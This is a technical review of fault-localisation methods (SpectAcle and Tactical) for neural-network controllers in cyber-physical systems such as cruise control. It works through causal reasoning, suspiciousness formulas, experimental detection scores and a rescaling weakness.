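Suppose the ego car drives at 30 metres per second towards a lead car that holds a steady 15. The gap is 75 metres and must not fall below 10. The controller computes an acceleration every tenth of a second, and the lowest it can command is -3 metres per second squared. To keep the arithmetic simple, we assume the car responds to commands instantly.

The ego car closes in at 15 metres per second. Full braking removes this difference in 5 seconds, during which the gap shrinks by

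$$\frac{15^2}{2 \times 3} = 37.5 \text{ metres}$$

Full braking must therefore begin while the gap is at least 47.5 metres. Suppose a fault makes the network hold the car's speed until the gap falls below 47 metres and then brake fully. At 1.8 seconds the gap is 48 metres, so the network returns an acceleration of 0. At 1.9 seconds the gap is 46.5 metres, so the network starts braking.

| Time (s) | 0 | 1.8 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | Smallest gap |
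|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gap if braking starts at 1.8 s (m) | 75.0 | 48.0 | 32.2 | 22.3 | 15.4 | 11.5 | 10.5 |
| Gap if braking starts at 1.9 s (m) | 75.0 | 48.0 | 31.8 | 21.6 | 14.4 | 10.2 | 9.0 |

The violation begins at about 6.1 seconds, but the last action that could have prevented it came at 1.8 seconds. In between, the network returned 42 actions, all of them full braking, and no controller could have done better at any of those steps.

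Labelling every action in the failing run "wrong", as the verdict on the run might suggest, would include these 42 actions. The action at 1.8 seconds does not look unusual. The network had returned the same acceleration, 0, in each of the previous 18 inferences, and the gap was only 1.5 metres larger at 1.7 seconds.

### Which action was the cause?

Under Halpern and Pearl's three conditions, a control action causes a violation if the action comes before the violation, the violation would not have happened without the action if everything else had stayed the same, and no smaller part of the action meets the first two conditions.

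The first condition holds automatically, because Lyu and colleagues examine only actions that precede the violation. The second requires another run that differs in only one action. A test suite is unlikely to contain such a run, since changing the lead car's behaviour usually changes many of the ego car's actions. The engineer therefore has to override the network's output at one moment and rerun the simulation.

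In each row of the table for the late-braking run, the engineer replaces a single action, an acceleration of 0, with full braking for a tenth of a second. The simulation can then either replay the later actions from the original run or let the network compute new ones.

| Action replaced | Smallest gap if the simulation replays the later actions (m) | Smallest gap if the network computes the later actions (m) |
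|---|---|---|
| None | 9.0 | 9.0 |
| At 1.8 s | 10.5 | 10.5 |
| At 1.0 s | 10.7 | 10.7 |
| At 0 s | 11.0 | 9.6 |

When the actions are replayed, replacing any one of the 19 actions before braking began prevents the violation. Each therefore meets all three conditions for a cause, so the definition does not single out the action at 1.8 seconds.

The last row shows that "everything else had stayed the same" is ambiguous in a loop. Braking briefly at the start leaves the gap slightly larger at 1.9 seconds, just over 47 metres, so the network holds the car's speed for another tenth of a second and the car still gets too close. The first action therefore counts as a cause if the later actions are held fixed, but not if the network is held fixed and its later actions can change.

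The engineer must also choose a replacement for the action. Replacing the action at 1.8 seconds with gentle braking, at -1 metre per second squared, still leaves a smallest gap of 9.5 metres. Whether holding the speed at that moment caused the violation therefore depends on which replacement the engineer chooses.

If the network starts braking another tenth of a second later, at 2.0 seconds, the smallest gap is 7.5 metres. Replacing any single action, even with full braking, then does not prevent the violation, but replacing the last two actions before braking prevents it. As Lyu and colleagues say, failures can come from a series of actions, so a search for causes has to consider sets of them.

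Lyu and colleagues call the second condition "very difficult" to guarantee, but replacing one action at a time is practical in a simulator. One cruise control run took them a little over three seconds, so replacing each of the 61 actions before the violation in the first example would take about three and a half minutes. The run that needs two replacements has 58 actions before its violation. These form 1,653 pairs, which would take an hour and a half to test. Testing larger sets soon becomes impractical, as it does for weights. A successful search identifies an action, but the engineer still has to find out which weights produced it.

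### The same run from a classic controller

A controller made of ordinary blocks can produce the same failure. Suppose the controller brakes fully whenever the gap is smaller than the safe distance, which it should compute as 10 metres plus 1.4 times the ego car's speed, but an engineer has set the Gain block to 1.23 instead of 1.4. At 30 metres per second, the controller computes a safe distance of 46.9 metres instead of 52, so it starts braking at 1.9 seconds instead of 1.6, and the gap shrinks to 9 metres. With the correct gain, the gap would never fall below 13.5 metres.

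All three obstacles also apply to this controller. No document specifies the correct acceleration at 1.8 seconds. The engineer can judge the accelerations only by their effect on the car, and the 42 actions just before the violation are still the best available. The obstacles therefore come from control, not from opacity. They are good reasons why DeepFault and Arachne do not work on controllers, but they cannot explain why tools for block diagrams should fail on a network.

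Yet the engineer can find this fault without replacing any actions. At second 0, six seconds before the violation and with the gap still at 75 metres, the signal for the safe distance already reads 46.9 instead of 52. The specification is enough to show that this reading is wrong. The engineer can also test the Gain block apart from the car. With an input of 30, it outputs 36.9 instead of 42. The engineer doesn't need to work out which action was decisive, because the signal is wrong whenever the car is moving.

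The network that produces the same run has no signal that anyone knows to be the safe distance, and so no local oracle. The table shows how the two difficulties combine:

| | Each output has a known right answer | Engineers can judge only the whole run |
|---|---|---|
| **Inner signals have a meaning that engineers can check** | A block that converts units | The classic cruise controller |
| **Inner signals have no such meaning** | An image classifier | The cruise control network |

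The engineer can check the inner signals of the classic cruise controller and the outputs of the image classifier, but can check neither in the cruise control network. The lack of both checks is a better argument than opacity alone, because it also explains why researchers could build localisation tools for image classifiers.

Classic controllers do not always have this advantage. Many contain an Integrator block that adds up past errors, and no specification gives its correct output at second 5, because that depends on the whole run so far. The engineer can still recompute the output from the recorded input, since the block's function is known. A gain that someone tuned on a test track until the car drove well is harder to check. If the gain is 0.8 and the car brakes late, no design document lists 0.9 as the correct value, and the engineer can judge the number only by running the car again.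 This is much the same problem as with a network, except that there may be three such numbers to try instead of 450.

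## Ranking weights by their influence on the control action

SpectAcle applies the verdict on a whole run to every inference before the violation, so it does not need a right answer for any single control action. It then looks for weights that strongly influenced the control action more often in failing runs than in passing ones. This can distinguish between the 450 weights of the larger cruise control network, which would all have the same spectrum under SimFL.

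### From test runs to a list of weights

SpectAcle runs every test and records the output of each neuron at each inference. If a run violates the requirement, trace diagnostics finds the moment $\tau$ when the violation begins, and SpectAcle ignores the inferences after $\tau$. If a run passes, SpectAcle uses all the inferences.

It then computes the forward impact of each weight at each inference. Lyu and colleagues took this idea from Arachne. A weight deep inside the network affects the control action only through the neuron it feeds, so SpectAcle uses two factors:

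$$\text{forward impact of } w_m = \left|\, \frac{w_m\, o_m}{\sum_i |w_i\, o_i|} \cdot \frac{\partial u}{\partial n} \,\right|$$

Here $o_m$ is the output of the neuron the weight comes from, $n$ is the output of the neuron it feeds, and $u$ is the control action. The sum covers all the weights that feed the same neuron, so the first factor is the weight's share of that neuron's input. The second factor is a gradient, which measures how much the control action changes when that neuron's output changes slightly.

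Suppose a neuron receives the values 4, 1 and 3 through weights of 0.5, -1 and 1. The products are 2, -1 and 3, and their absolute values add up to 6. If the acceleration changes by 0.6 for each unit of the neuron's output, the forward impacts are 0.2, 0.1 and 0.3.

Many weights have some influence on any given action, so SpectAcle uses a cut-off. In each layer, it sorts the weights by forward impact and counts the top $k$ as "executed" in that inference. Lyu and colleagues tried five values of $k$, from 10% to 50% of the number of weights that had a positive forward impact at some point in the tests.

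The spectrum counts inferences instead of tests. In a passing run, each inference adds 1 to a weight's ep if the weight is in the top $k$ and to its np if it is not. In a failing run, each inference adds to ef or nf in the same way, but the amount depends on the version of the tool. One version treats all inferences before the violation equally. The other gives more weight to those close to the violation, using a curve called a Hamming window:

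$$\Omega(t) = 0.54 - 0.46 \cos\left(\frac{\pi t}{\tau}\right)$$

This rises from 0.08 at the start of the run to 1 when the violation begins.

Without scaling, a failing run would count for less than a passing one because SpectAcle uses only part of it. The tool therefore scales up the amounts from failing runs so that both kinds of run contribute the same total. If a 50-second run violates the requirement at second 10, each inference in the equal version counts five times. With the Hamming window, whose average is 0.54, the amounts rise from 0.74 at the start to 9.26 at the violation.

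Finally, SpectAcle computes a suspiciousness score for each weight and returns the highest-scoring weights. The engineer decides how many. Lyu and colleagues tested Tarantula, Ochiai, Jaccard and two further formulas:

$$D^* = \frac{ef^{\,3}}{ep + nf} \qquad \text{Kulczynski2} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{ef}{ef+nf} + \frac{ef}{ef+ep}\right)$$

The exponent in D* is adjustable, and they set it to 3, as earlier researchers had done.

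### An example with two weights

Lyu and colleagues illustrate the counting with two weights and two tests, one passing and one failing. Each test has four steps, and the failing test violates the requirement at step 2. With $k$ = 1, only the weight with the higher forward impact at each step (shown in bold) counts as executed.

| Test | Weight | Step 0 | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
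| Passing | $w_1$ | **0.7** | **0.9** | 0.6 | **1.1** |
| Passing | $w_2$ | 0.3 | 0.5 | **0.8** | 0.2 |
| Failing | $w_1$ | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 | – |
| Failing | $w_2$ | **0.4** | **0.9** | **2.3** | – |

In the passing test, $w_1$ ranks first three times and $w_2$ once. In the failing test, $w_2$ ranks first at all three steps. Since the failing test has three inferences and the passing test has four, each inference in the failing test counts as 4/3, which raises the failing-test total for $w_2$ from 3 to 4.

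| Weight | ep | np | ef | nf | Jaccard | Kulczynski2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $w_1$ | 3 | 1 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| $w_2$ | 1 | 3 | 4 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.9 |

The Jaccard score of $w_2$ is 4/(4 + 0 + 1) = 0.8, so SpectAcle returns $w_2$ as the suspicious weight.

The forward impacts in this example are illustrative. The network has one hidden layer of two neurons, each with a single incoming weight. That weight's share of the neuron's input is always 100%, and the gradient is the neuron's outgoing weight, which never changes. The formula would therefore give each weight a constant forward impact, except at steps where its input was zero.

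### Which moments count most

The car in the earlier example starts full braking a tenth of a second too late. Of its 61 actions before the violation, the last 42 were full braking, the best action available.

These 42 actions make up 69% of the failing run's contribution to the spectra in the equal version and 92% with the Hamming window. The action at 1.8 seconds, the last one that could have prevented the violation, accounts for less than 1%. The spectra therefore mainly reflect which weights influence the acceleration during hard braking. If the passing runs contain less hard braking, those weights will look suspicious even if they are correct.

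Lyu and colleagues use the Hamming window because they think a wrong decision is more likely close to the violation. In their experiments, it did better than equal weighting in 62.9% of the comparisons and worse in 31.8%. This does not show that the wrong decisions came late, because a faulty weight is in the network throughout the run, and the moments before a violation may just differ most from anything in a passing run. Lyu and colleagues write that the method could benefit from identifying more precisely when an action becomes responsible.

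### 6,067 faulty controllers

The experiments started from nine networks that control four plants. Eight are feed-forward. The ninth, a steam condenser controller, is recurrent, which means it carries some internal values over from one inference to the next. Lyu and colleagues paired the networks with requirements in 13 combinations, each of which passed all 100 of its random tests.

For cruise control, one requirement covers distance and speed, and the other requires the car to restore a safe distance within five seconds. Under one requirement, the fuel controller must keep the air-to-fuel ratio within 20% of its target. Under the other, it must bring any deviation above 10% back down within 1.5 seconds. The steam condenser must hold its pressure between 87 and 87.5 from second 30 to second 35. The water level must stay within 0.86 of its target during three one-second periods.

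Lyu and colleagues altered one weight at a time and kept only the versions with a safety rate (the share of tests that still passed) between 10% and 90%, which left 574 versions. They combined these to build versions with more altered weights, keeping a combination only if it failed more tests than each of the versions it came from. Two of the steam condenser networks had too few single faults to combine, so for those they altered several weights directly.

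| Altered weights | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty versions | 574 | 1,887 | 1,471 | 1,195 | 940 | 6,067 |

The detection rate is the share of altered weights that appear in the returned list. It depends on the length of the list, so Lyu and colleagues calculated it for every length up to 20% of the weights and summarised the results as the area under the curve, which is essentially the average detection rate over those lengths. Random choice scores about 0.10, because the expected detection rate of a randomly chosen list rises steadily from 0 to 20% over that range.

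They also tested a simpler baseline, which counts a weight as executed whenever its forward impact is above zero, without selecting the top $k$. The table shows the detection scores with the Kulczynski2 formula. SpectAcle uses $k$ = 20%, the best setting overall, and the baseline counts all inferences equally.

| Controller (number of weights) and requirement | Faulty versions | SpectAcle, equal | SpectAcle, Hamming | All active weights | Random |
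|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control (200), distance and speed | 467 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Cruise control (200), recovery | 712 | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.18 | 0.10 |
| Cruise control (450), distance and speed | 534 | 0.19 | 0.18 | 0.19 | 0.10 |
| Cruise control (450), recovery | 752 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.26 | 0.10 |
| Fuel (450), deviation limit | 447 | 0.23 | 0.22 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| Fuel (450), recovery | 584 | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.10 |
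| Fuel (675), deviation limit | 427 | 0.36 | 0.37 | 0.26 | 0.10 |
| Fuel (675), recovery | 515 | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.14 | 0.10 |
| Steam condenser (300) | 159 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.19 | 0.10 |
| Steam condenser (675) | 128 | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.34 | 0.10 |
| Steam condenser, recurrent (18) | 27 | 0.63 | 0.60 | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| Water tank (50) | 477 | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.14 | 0.10 |
| Water tank (450) | 838 | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.13 | 0.10 |

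SpectAcle beat random choice on all 13 combinations, and statistical tests showed a large effect, so it does find something in the network that SimFL's coverage would miss.

The size of the advantage varies a lot. The two highest scores come from small groups of 128 and 27 faulty versions, and the recurrent network has only 18 weights, so a 20% list contains just three. On the larger cruise control network, SpectAcle found about twice as many altered weights as chance would for one requirement and 1.5 times as many for the other.

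According to the paper's abstract, SpectAcle "can detect most of the faults". Whether it does depends on how many weights an engineer is willing to examine. If the tool finds altered weights at a steady or slowing pace as the list grows, the longest list contains at most twice the average share of them. For six of the 13 combinations, that list would cover a fifth of the network's weights but contain less than half of the altered ones.

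Comparing SpectAcle with the baseline, which counts every active weight, shows how much it gains by selecting the most influential ones. For the smaller cruise control network and the requirement on distance and speed, the baseline was no better than chance (0.0994 against 0.0998), while SpectAcle scored 0.21. On the largest steam condenser network, the baseline did much better than chance (0.3436 against 0.0973), so activity alone helps considerably to locate the altered weights, but SpectAcle still did much better than the baseline.

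On the larger cruise control network, the selection did not help. SpectAcle and the baseline performed equally well on distance and speed. On the recovery requirement, the baseline scored 0.26, better than every version of SpectAcle, the best of which scored 0.22 with the largest $k$. Across all the experiments, SpectAcle was significantly better than the baseline, with a medium effect size, but an engineer with a new controller would not know in advance which method to trust.

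### How many of the listed weights are correct

Most of the weights in any such list are not faulty. In a network with 450 weights, a list of 20% contains 90, of which at most five are altered. Lyu and colleagues therefore measured the false discovery rate, the share of listed weights that they had not altered, and summarised it over the same list lengths.

| Controller and requirement | SpectAcle | All active weights | Random | Perfect ranking |
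|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control (450), distance and speed | 0.967 | 0.964 | 0.972 | 0.860 |
| Steam condenser (675) | 0.953 | 0.973 | 0.980 | 0.887 |

With the equal version and $k$ at 20%, SpectAcle closes only about 4% of the gap between random choice and a perfect ranking on the cruise control network, and about 30% on the steam condenser network.

The cruise control result looks much worse than the doubled detection score for the same network because short lists matter more here. A perfect ranking puts all the altered weights at the top, where they make up most of a short list. SpectAcle often places them in the first fifth of the ranking but seldom among the first few. This ranking may be good enough for a program that tries new values for 90 weights at once, but it is little help to an engineer who wants to examine five.

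### Influential weights and faulty weights

These experiments do not show how much of SpectAcle's success comes from comparing passing tests with failing ones. Each fault was a single altered weight, kept only if the change affected the outcome of at least ten of the 100 tests. The 13 combinations of network and requirement contain 5,043 weights, counting a network's weights once for each of its requirements, and only 574 (11%) produced a usable fault. The altered weights are therefore mostly influential ones. A tool that ranked weights by their average forward impact and ignored the test results might find many of them too, but Lyu and colleagues did not try this.

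Among the formulas, Kulczynski2 did best and Tarantula worst, which fits this suspicion. In an invented example, 27 of 100 tests fail. Weight A is in the top $k$ at every inference of every test. Weight B is in the top $k$ at 30% of the inferences in failing tests and 10% of those in passing tests.

| Weight | Tarantula | Ochiai | Jaccard | Kulczynski2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (always influential) | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.27 | 0.64 |
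| B (influential mainly in failing tests) | 0.75 | 0.40 | 0.24 | 0.41 |

Tarantula is the only one of these formulas that ranks B first; the others, including D*, rank A first. If the formulas' success came mainly from comparing passing and failing tests, Tarantula should have done well. Lyu and colleagues offer a different explanation, that Kulczynski2 strikes the right balance between ef and ep, while Ochiai and D* rely too much on ef. Ranking by forward impact alone would help decide between the two explanations.

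The altered weights may also stand out by their magnitude. Lyu and colleagues widened the range for new values by half. If the range is symmetric around zero and every value in it is equally likely, a third of the new values are larger in magnitude than any of the original weights. An engineer could find these by sorting all the weights by magnitude, without running any tests.

The faults are also less varied than the number 6,067 suggests. All 534 faulty versions of the larger cruise control network for distance and speed contain different combinations of the same 39 altered weights. If SpectAcle happens to rank one of those weights highly, the score can rise for many versions at once.

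All the faults were also injected, so the detection scores measure how well SpectAcle finds a small number of corrupted weights. They are weak evidence of how well it would work on a controller that learned the wrong behaviour, because computing a detection score there would require first deciding which weights are wrong.

### Cost and repairs

SpectAcle takes about nine minutes on average, with 312 seconds spent running the 100 tests, 190 seconds computing the forward impacts, and 42 seconds building the spectra and scores. Even a ranking only modestly better than chance could justify that time if it shortens the five-week search through every weight of the larger cruise control network.

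To test whether the listed weights help with repair, Lyu and colleagues selected three faulty versions of the most complex feed-forward network for each plant, with one, three and five altered weights respectively. They used the search tool from *Search-Based Repair of DNN Controllers of AI-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems* (Lyu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), which looks for new values for the listed weights that make more tests pass. The table gives the safety rate in per cent before and after repair.

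| Controller | One altered weight | Three altered weights | Five altered weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 73 → 100 | 11 → 100 | 55 → 100 |
| Fuel | 47 → 100 | 21 → 100 | 53 → 82 |
| Steam condenser | 16 → 100 | 74 → 100 | 82 → 100 |
| Water tank | 68 → 100 | 64 → 100 | 44 → 100 |

Eleven of the 12 repairs succeeded completely. But Lyu and colleagues used their knowledge of the faults to choose the lists. For each controller, they took the shortest list from any version of SpectAcle that contained every altered weight. An engineer with a faulty controller cannot do this without already knowing which weights are faulty. The repairs show that the search usually succeeds when the list contains all the faulty weights, but not that SpectAcle's ordinary output would lead to a repair. The search tool's own experiments also relied on knowing the faults, since their lists consisted of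 the faulty weights and some correct ones.

Lyu and colleagues also did not run the search on randomly chosen weights. Sohn and colleagues planned such a comparison for Arachne, with the same number of weights drawn at random from the same layer. Lyu and colleagues used the same 100 tests to locate the fault, guide the search and measure the result, so a safety rate of 100% does not show how the repaired car would behave in traffic outside those tests.

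### Rescaling a neuron can change the list

Rescaling a ReLU neuron (multiplying its incoming weights and bias by $c$ and dividing its outgoing weights by $c$) leaves the control action unchanged but divides the forward impact of each incoming weight by $c$. Each incoming weight's share of the neuron's input stays the same, because $c$ cancels out, but the gradient is $c$ times smaller, because each unit of the neuron's output now has less effect on the action. The forward impacts of all other weights do not change.

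A small network shows how this can change the result. Two neurons, P and Q, receive the values $h_1$ and $h_2$ from the layer before and determine the acceleration $u$:

$$P = \text{relu}(h_1 + h_2) \qquad Q = \text{relu}(h_1 + 2h_2) \qquad u = 0.3P - 0.2Q$$

In a passing test, $h_1$ is always 3 and $h_2$ is always 1, which gives an acceleration of 0.2. In a failing test, the values are 1 and 3, and the acceleration is -0.2. Suppose P's weight for $h_2$ is the faulty one and $k$ is 1.

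Now an engineer rescales P with $c$ = 3. Both of P's incoming weights rise from 1 to 3, and its outgoing weight falls from 0.3 to 0.1. The accelerations are still 0.2 and -0.2. The table shows the forward impacts, with the top weight for each test in bold, and the Jaccard scores.

| Weight | Passing, before | Failing, before | Score, before | Passing, after | Failing, after | Score, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
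| P, for $h_1$ | **0.225** | 0.075 | 0 | 0.075 | 0.025 | 0 |
| P, for $h_2$ (faulty) | 0.075 | **0.225** | 1 | 0.025 | 0.075 | 0 |
| Q, for $h_1$ | 0.120 | 0.029 | 0 | **0.120** | 0.029 | 0 |
| Q, for $h_2$ | 0.080 | 0.171 | 0 | 0.080 | **0.171** | 1 |

SpectAcle returns the faulty weight before the rescaling. After the rescaling, it gives that weight a score of 0 and returns a correct weight instead, although the original and rescaled networks behave identically in every test.

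*Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds* (2025) describes how each hidden neuron in a ReLU network can have its own scaling factor. In the larger cruise control network, the 450 ranked weights feed 30 neurons, with 15 weights each. Within one inference, scaling preserves only the order of weights that feed the same neuron. An engineer could therefore choose factors that move a neuron's weights to the top or bottom of their layer's ranking without affecting the car.

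The example shows that SpectAcle's list depends partly on how the neurons are scaled, which has nothing to do with the controller's behaviour. Nobody rescales a trained controller to mislead a tool, and SpectAcle beat random choice with the scales that training produced. Lyu and colleagues could measure how much the scaling matters by rescaling the neurons of their faulty networks at random and running SpectAcle again.

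The problem exists in this exact form only with ReLU or similar activation functions, and Lyu and colleagues do not state which function their controllers use. The baseline beat chance on 12 of the 13 combinations, which suggests ReLU. With sigmoid or tanh, forward impacts are almost never exactly zero, so the baseline would count nearly every weight as executed at every inference and have no basis for ranking them. This is only a hint, because the order in which a program lists tied weights could also produce such a result.

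Researchers who prune networks, removing the least important parts, have the same problem and have found ways around it. *Causal Mechanism Reduction* (2026) shows that rescaling can arbitrarily reorder a ranking of neurons by the variance of their outputs. Multiplying each neuron's variance by the squared size of its outgoing weights gives a ranking that rescaling does not change. *A Rescaling-Invariant Lipschitz Bound Based on Path-Metrics for Modern ReLU Network Parameterizations* (2024) presents a way to choose which weights to remove that is also unaffected by rescaling.

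A similar correction would stop the rescaling from changing forward impact. If SpectAcle also multiplied by the neuron's output $n$, that output would grow by a factor of $c$ while the gradient shrank by the same factor. In the example, however, the corrected measure wrongly ranks Q's weight for $h_2$ first in the failing test (1.2 against 0.9 for the faulty weight), both before and after the rescaling.

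The correction would also make SpectAcle miss any fault that keeps a neuron off throughout the failing runs. The published formula can give a positive forward impact to weights that feed a ReLU neuron whose output is zero, because the gradient measures what would happen if that output rose. With the correction, these weights would have a forward impact of zero. Lyu and colleagues leave neurons that fail to activate to future work. They also plan to try other ways of computing forward impact, which they call the core factor in how well the method works.

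## Ranking neurons by their activation over time

A neuron's weights stay constant during a run, but its output is a signal that rises, falls or stays high as the cars move. Tactical, the tool from Lyu and colleagues' paper on temporal neuron activation, searches these signals for patterns, such as a sharp rise within a second. It ranks neurons by how much more often a pattern occurs in failing runs than in passing ones.

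Lyu and colleagues ranked neurons by their activation patterns over time because a controller works through sequences of actions. A neuron that stays active for a while may contribute to a steady action such as constant braking, and one whose activation rises quickly may contribute to a brief action.

### Eight patterns

Zhang, Lyu and colleagues introduced the patterns in *FalsifAI* to measure how much of a controller's behaviour a set of tests has explored, so that a search for failing tests could favour inputs that produce new behaviour. Tactical uses them as eight alternative definitions of when a neuron counts as executed. Each definition has up to three settings: a threshold $h$, a duration $\Delta$ and a number of neurons $k$.

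Here is an invented trace of one neuron, with a reading every half second. The rank compares its output with those of the other neurons in its layer.

| Time (s) | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 2 | 2.5 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output $n(t)$ | 0 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Rank $r(t)$ | 5 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 4 |

With $h$ = 0.5, $\Delta$ = 1 second and $k$ = 2, the neuron meets five of the eight criteria. Each criterion requires its condition to hold at least once, at some moment $t$ or in some interval from $t$ to $t + \Delta$.

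| Criterion | Condition in words | In symbols | Met? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instant | The output exceeds the threshold | $n(t) > h$ | Yes |
| Instant top-k | The output is among the $k$ largest in the layer | $r(t) \le k$ | Yes |
| Persistent | The output exceeds the threshold throughout the interval | $n(t') > h$ for all $t'$ | No |
| Persistent top-k | The output is among the $k$ largest throughout the interval | $r(t') \le k$ for all $t'$ | Yes |
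| Positive differential | The output rises by more than the threshold within the interval | $n(t_2) - n(t_1) > h$ for some $t_1 < t_2$ | Yes |
| Negative differential | The output falls by more than the threshold within the interval | $n(t_1) - n(t_2) > h$ for some $t_1 < t_2$ | No |
| Monotonic increase | The output keeps rising throughout the interval | $n(t_2) > n(t_1)$ for all $t_1 < t_2$ | Yes |
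| Monotonic decrease | The output keeps falling throughout the interval | $n(t_2) < n(t_1)$ for all $t_1 < t_2$ | No |

The neuron's output exceeds 0.5 at seconds 1 and 2 but falls below that in between, so the neuron fails the persistent criterion. It meets the persistent top-k criterion because it ranks first or second in its layer throughout that interval.

### From test runs to a list of neurons

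The engineer chooses one criterion. Like SpectAcle, Tactical then runs every test and uses each neuron's outputs up to the start of any violation. It checks whether the criterion's pattern occurs in these outputs, and each test adds 1 to one of the neuron's four counts. If the pattern occurs in 20 of 27 failing tests and 15 of 73 passing ones, the neuron's Tarantula score is 0.78.

All neurons have the same record with plain coverage, but their records can differ when the criterion is an activation pattern, because a pattern can occur in some runs and not in others. The records differ only if the settings suit the network. A very low threshold may let every neuron meet the criterion in every run, and a very high one may let none meet it.

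Tactical also gives neurons less time to show the pattern in failing runs. Suppose a correct neuron shows it at random moments, once every 20 seconds on average. In a passing run of 50 seconds, the chance that the pattern occurs at least once is $1 - e^{-2.5}$, or 92%. In a run that fails at second 10, the chance is $1 - e^{-0.5}$, or 39%. The neuron's Tarantula score would be about 0.30, compared with 0.50 for a neuron that shows the pattern in every run, although neither score is evidence about the fault. SpectAcle scales up the counts from failing runs to avoid this kind of imbalance, but Tactical does not.

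### 3,504 faulty controllers

Lyu and colleagues tested Tactical on eight networks for the four plants they also used for SpectAcle. Pairing the networks with requirements gave 12 combinations that passed all 100 of their tests. The faulty versions contain one altered weight (532 versions), two (1,750) or three (1,222). A neuron counts as faulty if any of its incoming weights was altered. This time they drew the new values from the network's original range of weights, so no altered weight could stand out by being larger than all the others.

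They used 716 of the versions to choose the settings and the other 2,788 to measure the results. The two groups are not fully independent. Versions with two or three altered weights combine the changes from versions with one, so the same altered weight can appear in both groups.

The detection score, like SpectAcle's, is essentially the average share of faulty items found in lists of up to 20% of the candidates. In the larger cruise control network, the candidates are the 30 neurons after the first hidden layer. The longest list therefore contains six neurons, which have 90 incoming weights in total, the same number of weights as in SpectAcle's longest list. Random choice scores about 0.10 in both studies.

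| Controller (number of weights) and requirement | Instant | Positive differential | Best of the eight criteria | SpectAcle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control (300), distance and speed | 0.19 | 0.20 | 0.20 | – |
| Cruise control (300), recovery | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.11 | – |
| Cruise control (450), distance and speed | 0.21 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.19 |
| Cruise control (450), recovery | 0.26 | 0.21 | 0.26 | 0.15 |
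| Fuel (450), deviation limit | 0.27 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.23 |
| Fuel (450), recovery | 0.22 | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.17 |
| Fuel (675), deviation limit | 0.23 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.36 |
| Fuel (675), recovery | 0.21 | 0.19 | 0.23 | 0.26 |
| Steam condenser (300) | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.33 | 0.35 |
| Steam condenser (675) | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.17 | 0.62 |
| Water tank (50) | 0.12 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.23 |
| Water tank (450) | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.28 |

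Across all faulty versions, every criterion beat random choice with a large effect. The positive differential did best overall and came first on seven of the 12 combinations. Lyu and colleagues conclude that a rising output is a good sign that a neuron is involved in a control decision, while a falling output shows that the neuron's influence is fading.

The time patterns add little. Averaged over the 12 combinations, the positive differential scores 0.21 and the instant criterion, which checks only whether a neuron's output ever exceeded a threshold, scores 0.20. On the recovery requirement for the larger cruise control network, the instant criterion scored higher than the other seven criteria, and SpectAcle scored lower than its own plain-activity baseline.

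A neuron's output can also rise without being part of the mistake. In the earlier example of the car that brakes a tenth of a second too late, the control action changes only once before the violation, when full braking begins. Braking is the right action by then, so the neurons whose outputs rise at that moment would meet the criterion even if they are correct.

Tactical and SpectAcle do well on different networks. Of the ten combinations in both studies, Tactical's positive differential scores higher on four and SpectAcle on six. The comparison is rough because the faults differ and the Tactical figures are averages over seven suspiciousness formulas, while the SpectAcle figures are for its best formula only.

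The biggest difference is on the larger steam condenser network, where SpectAcle had one of its best results and the positive differential did no better than chance. The instant criterion and both differential criteria scored exactly 0.0997 there, probably because every neuron met all three criteria in nearly every run, which left the neurons tied. The two top-k criteria scored about 0.17, since only a few neurons in a layer can meet them at any moment.

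### Loose settings and larger test suites

All four criteria with a threshold worked best at the lowest threshold value. Lyu and colleagues set this value to the smallest output that any neuron produced, which is zero if the networks use ReLU. A neuron then meets the instant criterion if it was active at all during the run.

A threshold of zero would also help because six of the eight criteria would then give the same result before and after a ReLU neuron is rescaled, unlike SpectAcle's forward impact. Rescaling multiplies the neuron's output by a positive number, which does not change whether the output is above zero or rising. The two top-k criteria would still be affected because they compare the outputs of different neurons.

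An interval of 1.5 seconds worked better than 0.5 or 1, which does not fit this explanation. With a threshold of exactly zero, the length of the interval should hardly matter for the positive differential, because an output that rises over 1.5 seconds must also rise between two neighbouring readings in that time. The thresholds may not all have been zero, or the program may differ from the published definition.

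Lyu and colleagues also compared suites of 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100 tests. Each suite gave significantly better results than every smaller one, although the effects were small. Adding tests had not helped SimFL, but its smallest suite already had 200. If a controller passes 85% of its tests, a suite of 20 contains only about three failures, too few to distinguish between many neurons.

### Repairing planted and trained-in faults

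Lyu and colleagues then repaired 18 faulty controllers with the search tool they had also used for SpectAcle. The tool could change all the weights of the neurons that Tactical returned with the positive differential criterion and the Tarantula formula. Twelve of the controllers had one to three altered weights. These passed between 12% and 85% of their tests before repair and every test afterwards.

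The faults in the other six were not planted. For each of the six requirements, Lyu and colleagues trained networks until one failed some of its tests. If a network passed every test, they tried another training algorithm, and if no algorithm produced a failure, they changed the number or size of the layers.

| Controller and requirement | Neurons in each hidden layer | Weights | Safety rate before repair (%) | After repair (%) |
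|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control, distance and speed | 15, 15, 15 | 450 | 89 | 100 |
| Cruise control, recovery | 25, 25, 25 | 1,250 | 55 | 100 |
| Fuel, deviation limit | 15, 15, 15 | 450 | 60 | 100 |
| Fuel, recovery | 30, 30, 30 | 1,800 | 53 | 100 |
| Water tank | 15, 15, 15 | 450 | 66 | 100 |
| Steam condenser | 15, 15, 15, 15 | 675 | 85 | 100 |

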